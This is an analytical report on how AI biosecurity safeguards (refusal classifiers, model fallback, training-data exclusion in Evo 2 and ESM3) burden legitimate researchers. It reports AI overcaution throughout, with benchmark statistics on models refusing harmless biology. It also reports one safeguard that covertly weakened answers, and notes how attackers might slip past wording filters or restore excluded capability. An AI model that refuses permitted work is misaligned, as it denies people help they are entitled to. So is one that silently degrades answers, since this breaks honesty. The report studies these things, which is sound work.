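Configurations that refused more routine tasks also refused more concealed hazards (correlation 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that the filters react to surface wording, such as "pathogen" or "immune evasion", rather than to the underlying biology.

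The correlation by itself is weak evidence for that. A company that is strict about everything will refuse more of both kinds of task, whatever its filter responds to. The 16 data points also come from only four companies, and configurations that use the same model share a filter.

More tellingly, nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than concealed hazards. Treating the concealed hazards as the should-refuse set and the routine tasks as the benign set would give nearly every configuration a negative J. The gap widened as the biosafety level of the work rose from BSL-1 to BSL-3. A filter that tracked the real danger should have produced the opposite result.

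The experts deliberately avoided obvious warning terms in the concealed-hazard tasks, while the routine tasks contained many. The comparison therefore shows what a filter can miss when someone tries to get past it, but does not estimate how well the filter works on everyday requests.

Someone without training is more likely to state a dangerous aim in plain words, which a wording filter can catch. A skilled attacker may be able to put the dangerous part in a data file and describe the job in neutral terms. An honest virologist has no reason to hide anything and writes "pathogen" when the work involves one. So widening a wording filter to cover research methods will probably inconvenience honest experts more than dishonest ones.

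A possible remedy is to let the model examine a task before anyone refuses it. Wintermute and colleagues tried this by asking the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable rather than carry it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the concealed hazards, compared with 13% when they were simply given the tasks.

The researchers consider this promising, but in one GPT-5.5 configuration, the model's own refusals rose to 20% of the routine tasks, or a third of those that passed the filter. Telling a model to look for danger seems to make it identify a few more real hazards but also raise many more false alarms. The numbers are small because the filters had already blocked so many runs.

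### Questions reserved for verified researchers

BioTIER has the most questions and covers the most models of the three biology benchmarks. Marshall and colleagues had 15 specialists write 542 prompts by hand, and put each one to 52 models ten times between April and July 2026. The prompts form three sets matching the team's proposed access tiers: 249 on the most dangerous topics, 149 on dual-use research reserved for verified scientists, and 144 harmless ones.

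The team scored the first two sets together, counting a refusal of any of those 398 prompts as correct. Refusal rates on these prompts ran from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the harmless set, most models answered more than 98% of the questions. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 answered the fewest, at 76.3% and 78.7%.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes refusal of legitimate science as a "minority failure mode" for most public models. It adds that the overcautious models mostly refused questions close to dangerous subjects. About 60 of the harmless prompts are of this kind, on topics such as epidemiology, vaccines and the history of weapons programmes.

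Sonnet 4.6 consistently refused 33 harmless prompts, of which 23 were close to a dangerous subject. The other ten were among the 84 prompts on ordinary biology, a refusal rate of 12%. They included three of the six prompts on protein engineering. Six prompts are too few for a reliable rate, but the result fits Claude's frequent refusals of protein design in RefusalBench.

GPT-5.5's refusal rate on harmless requests varied with the type of request. It refused 57.9% of the benign prompts in RefusalBench and about 44% of the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal, but about 2% or less of BioTIER's harmless questions. Many BioTIER questions call for an explanation, while the tasks in the other two benchmarks involve design or analysis. GPT-5.5's safeguards seem to have rarely hindered people learning biology but often blocked people doing biological work. Some of the gap could also come from differences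 in the studies' judges, instructions and software.

BioTIER cannot measure what scientists lose to refusals in its middle set, which includes templates for laboratory safety paperwork as well as virology methods. Marshall and colleagues tested only ordinary access and did not report this set's refusal rate separately. Sonnet 4.6 had the top score, 96.4%, so it refused at least 135 of the set's 149 requests even if all its misses were in this set. Those refusals are correct for an anonymous member of the public, but a virologist without verified access gets them too.

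### Does the apparent skill of the asker matter?

AI models rated each BioTIER prompt from low to high on how skilled its writer seemed, based on the text. Of the data in the four benchmarks, these ratings come closest to distinguishing novices from experts. If models refused skilled-sounding requests more often than simple ones on equally dangerous topics, that would be direct evidence that the safeguards burden experts more than novices.

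Marshall and colleagues do not report refusal rates by skill, only a related statistic from an analysis of how the models' patterns of refusal differ. The largest difference, accounting for 61% of the variation, was in how often the models refuse. The second largest, accounting for 10%, was in which prompts they refuse. This second difference barely correlated with the skill score (−0.061, which could easily be chance). It correlated more with whether a prompt was practical or conceptual (0.360), because Anthropic's models refused conceptual questions more often than other companies' models did.

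So models do not seem to differ much from one another in how they treat skilled and unskilled askers, though all of them might still refuse one group more. Counting refusals by skill would not settle this, because the harmless prompts tend to sound less expert than the dangerous ones. The comparison would have to stay within a single risk set, and nobody seems to have published one that does.

### How quickly the results go out of date

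On 2 July, Marshall and colleagues retested four models they had first tested in May. On the prompts that models should refuse, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8's rate did not change. Grok's first place in RefusalBench also dates from May, so it may no longer hold.

Gemini's results show that a new filter need not block many more harmless questions. None of Gemini's refusals came from Google's filter in May and nearly all of them did in July, yet the share of harmless questions it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. This is good news for students and others who ask general questions. The effect on researchers is less clear, because the extra refusals include questions from the middle set that verified scientists should be able to ask.

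A scientist whose request fails can also try another model, and so can an attacker. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 prompts that models were supposed to refuse. Marshall and colleagues did not check the quality of the answers, so a researcher who switches to a more permissive model may get a worse answer.

### Chemistry and physics

Very little of this evidence concerns chemistry or physics. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test. The researchers put 2,400 hazardous and 600 harmless questions from 12 disciplines to 31 AI systems. They made each harmless question by keeping the alarming words of a hazardous one and changing its purpose to defence, detection or emergency care. One harmless question asks how a forensic laboratory should measure the solvent diethyl ether in blood.

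| Model | Harmless questions refused | Hazardous questions refused | Difference (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.8% | 54.5% | −0.203 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.0% | 18.8% | −0.072 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | 59.6% | 0.029 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.8% | 61.2% | 0.524 |
| OpenAI o3 | 16.8% | 82.2% | 0.654 |

Sonnet 4.6 refused harmless questions more often than hazardous ones. This is further evidence that wording drives refusals, since the harmless questions kept the warning words and changed only the intent. The 74.8% figure therefore doesn't show how often a chemist would be refused in normal work, where few questions are built around such words.

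Li and colleagues do not break the refusals down by discipline, and the 12 disciplines include law, economics and sociology. Even if each discipline contributed 50 harmless questions, all of Sonnet 4.6's roughly 449 refusals could have fallen outside chemistry and physics. The study therefore suggests that overcautious refusals extend beyond biology, but it gives no rate for chemistry or physics. SecureBio plans to extend BioTIER to chemical, radiological and nuclear topics.

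In the same study, GPT-5.4 refused few of the hazardous questions, but its answers scored as the least harmful of any standard model's (1.78 on a scale that runs to 5). o3 refused most often, and the answers it did give scored 3.37. A model that answers in general terms and leaves out the dangerous detail may hinder a scientist less than one that refuses outright, although a researcher who needs that detail still won't get it.

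### Who wrote the tests

Some of the authors have a commercial interest in the result. RefusalBench's five authors all work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, and BioSecBench-Refusal comes from LatchBio and American Wetware. Companies that build or rely on AI tools for biology lose business or time when models refuse, so they have a reason to choose tasks that models are likely to refuse. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle, a co-author of the benchmark, on using the leading models for bioengineering in May 2026: "my daily experience is one of frustration."

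The benchmark that found the least refusal of harmless science also has backers with a stake in the result. SecureBio produced it, and several AI firms helped pay for it. Marshall and colleagues state that the funders had no part in the design or analysis.

These interests are more likely to have influenced the choice of prompts than the counting of refusals. RefusalBench's choice is the easiest to check, because the paper publishes its code and all 141 main prompts, though it withholds the 15 dangerous prompts. Wintermute and colleagues released only two of their 107 tasks, for security reasons, so outsiders cannot judge whether the other routine tasks are typical of laboratory work. OpenAI and Anthropic have the opposite incentive, yet they acknowledge the same general problem.

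### How harmless the routine tasks are

Another objection is that the refused work may not be safe. Wintermute and colleagues acknowledge that their routine tasks are not "perfectly safe" and that a developer could reasonably refuse some of them. But they argue that refusing a method from the published literature sets a stricter standard than scientific journals do.

The comparison with journals is only partly fair. A journal's editors usually know who did the work and where, and they judge a finished study. A chatbot provider often doesn't know who the user is or which laboratory they work in, and the model may then adapt the published method to a new target. So a 74% refusal rate on routine tasks does not mean the safeguard was wrong 74% of the time.

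This objection applies less to RefusalBench's benign prompts, because they concern human proteins with no security flag. It applies even less to BioTIER's harmless set, because specialists agreed that models should answer every question in it. Refusal rates across models ranged from 0% to 91.5% on RefusalBench's benign prompts and from about 0% to 24% on BioTIER's harmless set.

Whether a refusal was justified, however, makes little difference to how much scientists lose. A toxicologist developing an antivenom loses the same help whether the refusal was a mistake or a reasonable precaution. The risk in the routine tasks is a reason to accept some of that loss.

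## Records from deployed models: blocked requests, complaints and corrections

Benchmark results depend on which questions the testers chose. Developers also hold records of what users asked and how often a safeguard intervened, and users publish complaints. The most detailed public record of this kind concerns the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 and revised in August.

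### Why a filter aimed at experts stopped beginners

Anthropic's earlier models had classifiers for a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Fable 5 kept those and added a much broader one, which sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic said in its launch post of 9 June that it no longer relied on the narrow classifiers alone because it worried that well-resourced malicious actors would seek help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, outperformed specialised protein models at predicting which altered versions of a virus's shell would assemble. The virus was a harmless type used to carry gene therapies into cells, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous one.

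Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with Fable 5, that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Its strongest evidence on novel weapons came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, used the model to plan how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with plant-disease specialists. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The sample was small, and Anthropic describes no comparison teams working without the model, so the generalists might have won anyway.

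The new classifier was therefore aimed mainly at experts, but it also blocked schoolchildren's questions. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. Blocking a whole subject is quicker than training a classifier to tell a virologist's dangerous request from a pupil's harmless one.

According to Anthropic, the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. Biology users lost little compared with that delay, because they would have been using Opus 4.8 anyway. The exception was people using tools built on the API without a fallback, who got no answer at all. A launch with a precise classifier would have given biology users access to the best model available.

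Anthropic justified the block partly by pointing to state weapons programmes. In August it cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. But in June it had written that a determined, highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unprotected abilities, for instance by stealing the model, though it did not think such states were prioritising this. The classifier is probably more effective against capable groups that lack a state's ability to steal the model, and Anthropic judged that the classifier reduced the risk significantly.

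### Complaints in June and July

Within days, reporters at The Verge and Business Insider found in tests that even "What are mitochondria" was sent to Opus 4.8, as were questions about mRNA vaccines, prions and the basic mechanisms of cancer, according to the news site Silicon Canals. The Silicon Canals article misquotes Anthropic's launch figure as "more than 95%" of sessions, when Anthropic had written less than 5%, so its details need some caution.

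A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, made the more serious complaint that the classifier was firing at essentially the first message of new sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Since the classifiers also check files and stored memory, a project about infectious disease might trigger a block whatever the researcher typed, which could have stopped an epidemiologist from getting help with ordinary programming.

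*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) described the overblocking as a running joke and reported that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

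The loudest protest that week was about another Fable 5 safeguard, which was meant to stop the model from helping people build competing frontier AI models. At first, it weakened answers without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, and within about a day it apologised and promised to make the intervention visible. The biology block almost certainly affected far more requests, but Anthropic took eight weeks to narrow it.

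The two fixes were not equally hard, since showing users a notice is easier than retraining a classifier. Still, given the contrast, the volume of complaints is a poor guide to how many people a safeguard affects. AI developers are numerous and vocal on social media, and many of them objected mainly to the secrecy. Anthropic's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff" also concerned the safeguard they objected to, and it never described the broad biology block as a mistake. It told biology users that it had expected the false positives, knew they would be frustrating and would reduce them.

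Some users complained about fallback without realising it. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that when the model returned in July, many users were convinced it had become less intelligent. Outside testing showed that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's apps show a notice when they switch models, but in Claude Code the switch appeared in a log entry separate from the answer's text, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains. A count of complaints about biology safeguards would miss users who reported only that the model seemed worse.

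The suspension also limited how long the original classifier was in use. On Anthropic's own services, it applied to the public for four days in June and then from some point in July until 6 August, about six weeks in total at most.

### How Anthropic rewrote the rules in August

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's written rules, which it calls a constitution. It described harmless uses in detail so that the classifier would allow them, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then retrained the classifier and checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research requests.

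Anthropic describes requests as falling on a spectrum from clearly harmless, through very probably harmless and dual-use research, to clearly harmful. The classifier blocks everything beyond a set point. The August revision moved that point closer to the harmful end, which shrank the safety margin but left dual-use research blocked.

A developer can reduce false positives by moving the boundary to block fewer requests, or by making the classifier better at telling dangerous requests from legitimate ones. Moving the boundary alone also gives an attacker more room to disguise a request, a risk that improving the classifier can avoid. Anthropic reports doing both, but it gave no figure for how many dangerous requests the old and new versions missed, so outsiders cannot tell how much security, if any, it gave up.

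Patients, students and clinicians benefited most. Anthropic expected far fewer fallbacks on educational questions and questions about laboratory results and symptoms, and more help for health professionals with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional researchers gained little.

### Two meanings of the 85% reduction

In August Anthropic reported that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in its testing. In September it described the same change as an 85% fall for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second claim is narrower, and the difference matters most to researchers, whose requests are often more advanced.

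Suppose that the original classifier blocked 100 biology requests, 10 from professional research and 90 from everyday questions. If the new one blocks 85% fewer requests overall but still blocks all 10 research requests, the 15 blocked requests include only 5 everyday questions. Everyday blocks have fallen by 94% while research blocks haven't fallen at all, so research's share of blocked requests has risen from a tenth to two-thirds.

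If the 85% applies only to everyday questions, the total fall depends on what share of the original blocks were research requests. If the old classifier blocked 40 research requests and 60 everyday ones, the new one would block all 40 and only 9 of the 60, a total fall of 51%. The August version of the claim can be true only if research requests made up no more than 15% of the original blocks, or if the new classifier also stopped blocking some of them.

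On either reading, the change was large for patients and students. In June the app had sent 48.6% of Adiniaev and colleagues' health questions to the weaker model. If Anthropic's 85% reduction applied evenly across subjects, that share would fall to about 7%, and the 17.4% refusal rate that Okonkwo and colleagues reported on US medical licensing questions would fall to 2.6%. The reduction may not have been even, so these are only projections.

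### Biology on Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Requests about life-science research and development still went to Opus models. When Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, it noted that researchers in biology and chemistry would still be limited to Opus-class models.

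Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, also has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards". Organisations doing biomedical research can apply through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program to use Mythos 5.2, the same model with more permissive safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also directs life scientists to this programme. Anthropic does not seem to have published a new fallback rate for biology on Fable 5.2. As in August, researchers can apparently use the general model for everyday biology but must apply for access to do other biology work.

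How much a researcher loses by getting Opus depends on the gap between the two models. In blinded comparisons at launch, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Although the company's own staff were judging its product, the result suggests a sizeable loss for people whose work is forming hypotheses. The gap can also grow with each release. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Opus 5, the fallback model for biology, scored 29.0%. Fable 5.1's score probably understates what it could do without safeguards, because Opus 5 completed any biology tasks they blocked.

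Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* states that users pay for requests the biology classifier blocks before an answer begins, but not for those the cybersecurity classifier blocks at that stage. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads), a blocked request with 100,000 tokens of research files would cost about a dollar, and a short question far less than a cent. Anthropic charges for these requests to disrupt coordinated attacks, and says biology is among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates.

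Anthropic's definition of a false positive doesn't count a virologist's blocked request as an error, but the block still hinders the virologist's work. The same applies on Opus 5 and 5.5, where Anthropic also runs biology classifiers, so a researcher whose request falls back from Fable to Opus can be blocked again.

### What "under 5% of sessions" can hide

On launch day Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts justified blocks together with mistaken ones, so it is not an error rate. It also combines biology and chemistry with cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model. The larger problem is that it is a share of all sessions, including the many that had nothing to do with biology.

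Let *b* be the share of sessions that concern biology, and *t* the share of those sessions in which the safeguard triggers. Biology then contributes *b* × *t* to the overall rate:

5% × 100% = 5%

If 5% of sessions concerned biology, a classifier that blocked all of them would produce a rate of 5%. If 4% did, it could block them all and another 1% of sessions for cybersecurity. The published figure limits the share of biology sessions blocked only if biology makes up more than 5% of sessions. If biology makes up 10%, the safeguard could trigger in at most half of the biology sessions, and if it makes up 20%, in at most a quarter. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published *b*, the share of sessions that concern biology, for Fable 5. Without it, a biologist can't use the 5% figure to estimate how often their sessions would be blocked. The figure is compatible with Anthropic's statement that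 it launched with almost all biology blocked.

Another weakness is that Anthropic published the figure on launch day and attributed it to "early data", so it can hardly describe the public's use of the model. The early testers named in the launch post include Stripe, Cognition, Hebbia and IMC, which are software and finance companies. If these companies were typical, biology probably came up less often in the early data than in later public use.

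Session counts also don't measure how much each user lost, because a session with one blocked request counts the same as a session with fifty. Anthropic's app stays on the weaker model, Opus, after a switch, so a block on the first of 20 questions may count as one fallback even though Opus answers all 20.

The trigger rate can even fall because users have given up. If 50,000 of 1,000,000 sessions concern biology, and a classifier blocks all of those and nothing else, the trigger rate is 5%. If half of the biology users then leave, the classifier still blocks every biology session, but there are only 25,000 of them among 975,000, and the rate falls to 2.6%. The safeguard has not improved, and the users behind the other 25,000 sessions have lost the service altogether.

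Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so the difference between their scores on the same tasks is a fairly direct measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Anthropic reported scores of 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. As paddo points out, cybersecurity safeguards caused this 5.1-point drop on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A similar comparison on ordinary laboratory tasks would be much more informative for biologists than a share of sessions.

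### Other published figures

Anthropic's published figures for weapons classifiers were much lower before Fable 5. An early prototype of its "constitutional classifiers" refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version, tested in early 2025, raised refusals on a sample of Claude's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer design refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

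The numbers are so small mainly because those classifiers covered a narrower range of weapons questions. These numbers have the same denominator problem, however. An increase of 0.38 percentage points across all traffic could mean a barely noticeable change for everyone, or it could mean that people in one specialty, who sent 1% of the traffic, had 38% of their requests refused.

The nuclear classifier has the best published result. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, and announced it in August 2025. NNSA supplied indicators for distinguishing worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. On artificial test prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the requests about weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones.

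A small test with no false positives does not prove that the true rate is zero. If the test had 150 harmless prompts, for example, the rate could still be as high as about 2%. Artificial prompts are also tidier than real conversations. After deployment, Anthropic found that the classifier had wrongly flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East, which a second review identified as harmless. Even so, harmless requests are probably easier to separate from dangerous ones in nuclear science than in biology, because a radiologist or a reactor engineer seldom needs the details of a bomb, whereas a vaccine researcher may need the same methods as an attacker.

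OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published a false-positive rate for their biology safeguards on ordinary traffic. OpenAI's figures tend to describe detection instead. In April 2025, it reported that a monitor for its o3 model would have caught 98.7% of the dangerous biology conversations its testers had produced, missing 4 of 309. A monitor that blocked all biology would have caught 100%, so this figure does not show how often legitimate work would be blocked. Google has reported in its model cards how "unjustified refusals" changed from one Gemini model to the next, but the figure covers all subjects and gives no starting level, so a biologist cannot work out how often Gemini refuses.

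| Safeguard | Published figure | What the figure is measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, 2025 | Refusals up 0.38 percentage points | Sample of ordinary traffic, all subjects |
| Newer version, January 2026 | 0.05% refused | Ordinary traffic, all subjects |
| Anthropic and NNSA's nuclear classifier, 2025 | No false positives | Artificial prompts |
| Fable 5 at launch, all safeguards except that on AI development | Under 5% | Early sessions, all subjects |
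| Fable 5's limits on AI development | About 0.03% | All traffic (estimate) |
| Fable 5's biology classifier after revision | About 85% fewer fallbacks | Biology requests, compared with launch |
| OpenAI's monitor for o3, 2025 | 98.7% caught | Dangerous conversations only |
| Google's Gemini models | Change in unjustified refusals | Test prompts, compared with the previous model |

Each row uses a slightly different measure, so it would be a mistake to rank the companies by these numbers. Outside tests allow a fairer comparison. In one, Wintermute and colleagues found that OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of routine research tasks.

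### People missing from the records

A developer's logs record blocked requests, but often not what the person did next. Anthropic's help page advises users to edit a blocked message and try again. Someone who succeeds on the fourth attempt leaves three blocks in the log but loses only a few minutes, while someone who gives up after the first attempt leaves one block and may never get the answer. Counting blocks therefore makes the first person look three times as badly affected as the second.

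Logs of blocked requests don't record researchers who never try the model. The same page advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research and drug development. A toxicologist who follows this advice and uses another company's model generates no blocked requests. As more researchers learn of the restriction, the logs will show less of its burden on legitimate research.

Anthropic keeps some of the data it would need for a better estimate. At launch, it announced that it would retain all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to identify false positives, and then delete it in almost all cases. Specialists could review a random sample of the blocked requests and sort them by subject and apparent purpose. But since September, eligible business customers have been able to use the Fable models without having their data retained. If drug companies are among them, the logs may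 be least complete for some of the heaviest professional users.

Public complaints are biased differently, toward obvious mistakes and people with an audience. Anyone can see that blocking a question about mitochondria is silly, so a screenshot of it spreads quickly. A virologist who posts a blocked request about growing a pathogen may reveal unpublished work, and many readers will think the block was right. The August revision dealt mainly with the obvious mistakes, so complaints could become rarer even if professional researchers are no better off.

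## Experiments on design tools trained without dangerous data

Scientists can download many design tools and run them on their own computers, so the developers have no log of blocked requests. Often the tools don't block requests at all. A tool trained without hazardous data will still make a prediction about a human virus, but the prediction will probably be poor. Researchers can measure how poor by comparing it with laboratory results, as the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3 have done.

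### How missing data weakens a model

Evo 2 learned from DNA by predicting each letter from the letters before it. With enough training, such a model gives a higher probability to sequences that resemble working genes than to sequences that don't. Biologists can use these probabilities to assess mutations, because a change that makes a gene much less probable is likely to damage the gene.

A model trained without data on human viruses has little basis for evaluating their genes. A vaccine designer may want to know which changes a viral protein could undergo and still work, since the virus may evolve in that direction. An attacker might want the same information, and the model's predictions would be equally poor for both. Students and patients rarely need such predictions, so the loss to legitimate users falls almost entirely on specialists.

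### What Evo 2's makers left out

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, built Evo 2 with NVIDIA, Stanford University and others, and released it in February 2025. They trained the model on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from organisms ranging from bacteria to humans. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, to avoid spreading the ability to manipulate and design dangerous human viruses. Because anyone can download Evo 2, they could not rely on vetting users or screening requests.

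The team's rule is broader than its purpose. Eukaryotes include plants, fungi and insects, so the rule also removed the viruses of wheat and honeybees. A plant pathologist probably loses as much as an influenza researcher, although the team tested mutation predictions only on viruses that infect humans.

The team tested Evo 2 on 18 laboratory datasets on viral proteins, including those of influenza, HIV and SARS-CoV-2. Each dataset records how well many mutated versions of a protein work. Evo 2's scores did not correlate with these measurements. One dataset covered AAV2, a virus whose shell is used in gene therapy to carry genes into cells, so the loss also affects people who don't study dangerous diseases. When the team gave the model part of a viral protein to complete, the result was effectively random.

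Evo 2 did much better on organisms in its training data. On bacterial and human proteins, it was competitive with leading protein models of the same type. A classifier built on Evo 2 to find damaging mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, reached an AUROC of 0.95, which means it would rank a randomly chosen damaging mutation above a randomly chosen harmless one 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The exclusion therefore does little or no harm to a cancer geneticist's work.

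The model still served some virologists well because its training data included bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a March 2026 project update, reports that 16 of 285 phages designed with the model multiplied and suppressed their target bacteria. Such phages might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics. Patrick Cai, a synthetic biologist not involved in the phage research, called it "an important milestone" in The New York Times (2026).

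### The same model with and without viral data

Evo 2's results are an imperfect measure of how much excluding viruses from the training data weakens a model. The team did not report a version trained with the viruses included, so the comparison is between Evo 2's performance on human viruses and on other organisms, and viruses may be harder to predict even for a model trained on them.

EvolutionaryScale, the company behind the protein model ESM3, ran a better-controlled test. Before training the downloadable version, it removed virus data and some proteins from organisms on the select agent list, according to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. For comparison, it trained a model of the same size on unfiltered data, using the same amount of computing.

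| Test | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations, 28 viral datasets (correlation) | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Effects of mutations, 189 other datasets (correlation) | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Structures of viral proteins (accuracy, maximum 1) | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The filter cut the correlation for viral proteins by about 39% and barely changed it for other proteins. A score of 0.17 is roughly what a biologist would get from BLOSUM62, a standard table of how readily one amino acid replaces another, which contains nothing specific to the protein being studied. The filter harmed predictions of viral structures much less, so a scientist who only needs a protein's shape may hardly notice it.

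EvolutionaryScale removed 10.6 million sequences, equal to about 0.4% of the 2.78 billion natural proteins its model learned from. That percentage is a poor guide to what virologists lose. The company also deleted keywords linked to viruses and toxins, which made up 14% of the keywords users can enter to describe a protein's function. This could also hinder antivenom researchers.

The table also suggests how much Evo 2's results might overstate the effect of excluding data. With the filter, ESM3's correlation was 0.28 lower for viral proteins than for others (0.45 − 0.17). Without the filter, it was still 0.18 lower (0.46 − 0.28), about two-thirds of that gap. *Intrinsic dataset features drive mutational effect prediction by protein language models* found that ESM-2, an earlier model without such a filter, also did worse on viral proteins, across 41 viral and 33 cellular datasets.

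### What returned with the missing data

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, measured how much capability Evo 2 regained when they trained it on the kind of data its developers had excluded. They compared the released model with a version further trained on genomes of human viruses and a control version further trained on genomes of bacteriophages.

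Their first measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better. Guessing evenly among DNA's four letters gives a perplexity of 4. On 12 human viruses that no version had trained on, the released model's median was 3.83, only slightly better than guessing. Restoring human-virus data lowered the median to 3.55, which is like raising the probability the model gives to the correct letter from 26% to 28%.

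Even this small gain may not come entirely from the restored viruses. The control version reached 3.73, which was not statistically significantly different from the human-virus version's score. The team suspects the released model did a little worse than it should have because they had to shorten the stretch of DNA it could process at once.

The results on immune escape are more convincing. Escape mutations help a virus evade antibodies, and vaccine designers try to anticipate them. The released model and the control were no better than chance at identifying such mutations in SARS-CoV-2. The version trained with human-virus data reached an AUROC of 0.59, although that data included no SARS-CoV-2 genomes. EVEscape, a tool built for this task, reached 0.8.

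Excluding the data therefore matters little to someone updating a COVID-19 vaccine, because EVEscape is far better than Evo 2 at this task even when the data is restored. The loss could be larger for a new virus that has no specialised tool. Black and colleagues restored only a limited amount of data, and a model trained on viruses from the start might have learned more. The partial recovery also suggests that data exclusion may not permanently protect an openly released model.

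More data would not necessarily make a general model useful for predicting escape. In *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026), no setup averaged a correlation above 0.046 on escape datasets. Many escape mutations look like damage to the protein, so a model good at recognising damage can rank them the wrong way round.

### From a prediction score to a vaccine

None of these experiments measured whether any vaccine was lost or delayed. Choosing which viral protein to put in a vaccine is one early step, before manufacture, animal studies and clinical trials. A better prediction might save weeks of laboratory work at that step, or none if the laboratory would have tested every candidate anyway.

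The choice of test data adds to the difficulty, because researchers can score a model only on viral proteins whose mutations somebody has already measured. A virologist can look up those measurements. Predictions are most valuable for viruses that nobody has measured, but researchers can't score those predictions.

Past work shows that models trained on viral data can be useful. *ESM3* describes how BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted an earlier ESM model from EvolutionaryScale to coronavirus spike proteins. Their system flagged all 16 COVID-19 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. The system's value as a warning also depends on how many harmless variants it flagged. Other scientists used ESM models to improve antibodies against SARS-CoV-2.

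BioNTech and InstaDeep did their own additional training, which a small laboratory may not have the computers or staff to do. Some academic groups do build their own models. One group built *Protein Set Transformer*, a model for studying viruses in bulk. The group kept human viruses in the training data and judged the risk low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses infect humans. Excluding virus data from general tools therefore probably hinders well-equipped virology groups less than others in the field.

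Black and colleagues argue that an attacker can tolerate failed designs better than a vaccine maker can, because a failed weapon harms its maker's aims less than a failed vaccine harms public health. If so, a safeguard that makes predictions somewhat less reliable might hinder the vaccine maker more than the attacker. This applies less to a safeguard that reduces predictions to guesswork, as Evo 2's data exclusion nearly did.

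A direct test would have vaccine teams do the same design work with and without a model trained on human viruses, and compare their time and results. Nobody appears to have published one.

### A proposal to control the data instead

When a developer leaves data on viruses out of a model's training, the restriction affects every user, including trustworthy ones. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling access to the data instead, so that approved scientists could still train models on it. The paper sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs).

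| Level | Data covered | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs of use |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Identity checks |
| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use |
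| BDL-4 | Data on variants with enhanced traits, from families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

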